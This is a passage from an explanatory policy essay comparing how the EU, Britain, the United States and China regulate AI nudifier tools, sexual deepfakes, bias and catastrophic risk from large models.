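The EU's ban applies to those who offer or use the systems, so the Commission is approaching other companies through the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it sent Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing. In Britain, a host that unknowingly stores a nudifier commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly once it knows. A host that ignores a clear warning loses this protection,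 so victims and campaigners have a reason to notify hosts.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to go further by imposing duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and companies that register web addresses. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight were shown in fake images still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier. The rest of the count includes search results for pages that may never have held an image, so the total is better evidence of how widely these sites use politicians' names than of how many fakes exist.

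Legal duties would have an advantage over the informal pressure that payment companies put on Civitai, because a court could review them. But a badly written duty could still push lawful adult sites offline.

### The United States and free speech

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps only after someone has made the image and the victim has found it. The act doesn't restrict image generators or ban making a fake and keeping it private. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

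Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms with two days to decide on removal requests will remove lawful pictures to be safe, and that the act has no penalty for dishonest requests. These objections concern what people can publish, whereas a ban on tools may stop people from making lawful pictures, though it leaves existing ones online.

Some states have tried to restrict the tools themselves. A change to California law, effective January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running. If such a company receives evidence about the service and doesn't stop supplying it within 30 days, the law presumes that the company knew what it was supporting. A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 targeted nudifiers directly and proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

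American courts have given lawmakers some guidance, though none of the following cases was about a nudifier:

- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of children that involved no real child. A law limited to identifiable people avoids much of this problem.
- The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. They relied heavily on privacy, which fits fakes less neatly because a fake reveals no true secret.
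- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.
- In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, partly because it threatened satire.

A narrow ban on nudifiers has a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge because it targets what a tool does to real people. A ban on general generators would be much harder to defend, because most of what they make is lawful expression. EU lawmakers faced the same objection and argued in the regulation's preamble that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented.

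### China's real-name rules

China restricts users more broadly than the EU or Britain. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI image generation, have applied since January 2023. Providers must verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish anything. A service that edits faces must prompt users to tell the person in the picture and get that person's separate consent. App stores must check that providers have completed the required security assessments and registration.

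Requiring users to give their real names, like requiring payment, makes offenders easier to trace. But the same rules forbid content that the government considers a threat to national security or social stability, so they also make it easier to trace someone who caricatures a politician. A democracy that copied the identity check would need strict limits on who could see the records and why.

The rules also don't apply when a model is used outside China. Indicator found that at least two nudifiers sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A person in Germany can use one of these sites without showing identification to anyone in China.

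### Bias and catastrophic risk

Neither the EU's ban nor Britain's two offences restricts a generator because of bias. The 2026 regulation lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. For ordinary AI systems, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias. The EU has postponed stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until at least December 2027, and a general image generator isn't normally classed as high-risk.

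China comes closer to restricting access because of bias. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and build models. Many services offered to the public must also pass a security assessment, and the official testing standard includes discriminatory content, so a biased generator could be delayed. The assessment also covers political content, so a delay alone would not show that officials were worried about stereotypes.

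Laws on catastrophic risk mostly apply to the largest models, whatever those models produce. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a developer that follows the EU's voluntary code should divide responsibility for these risks among its staff, but does not cover who may use the developer's products.

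A separate image generator is unlikely to reach that threshold, but one built into a very large chat model could come under these rules as part of that model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, making mandatory some of what companies had done voluntarily. It doesn't require them to restrict public access to a model. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026, but neither was an image generator.
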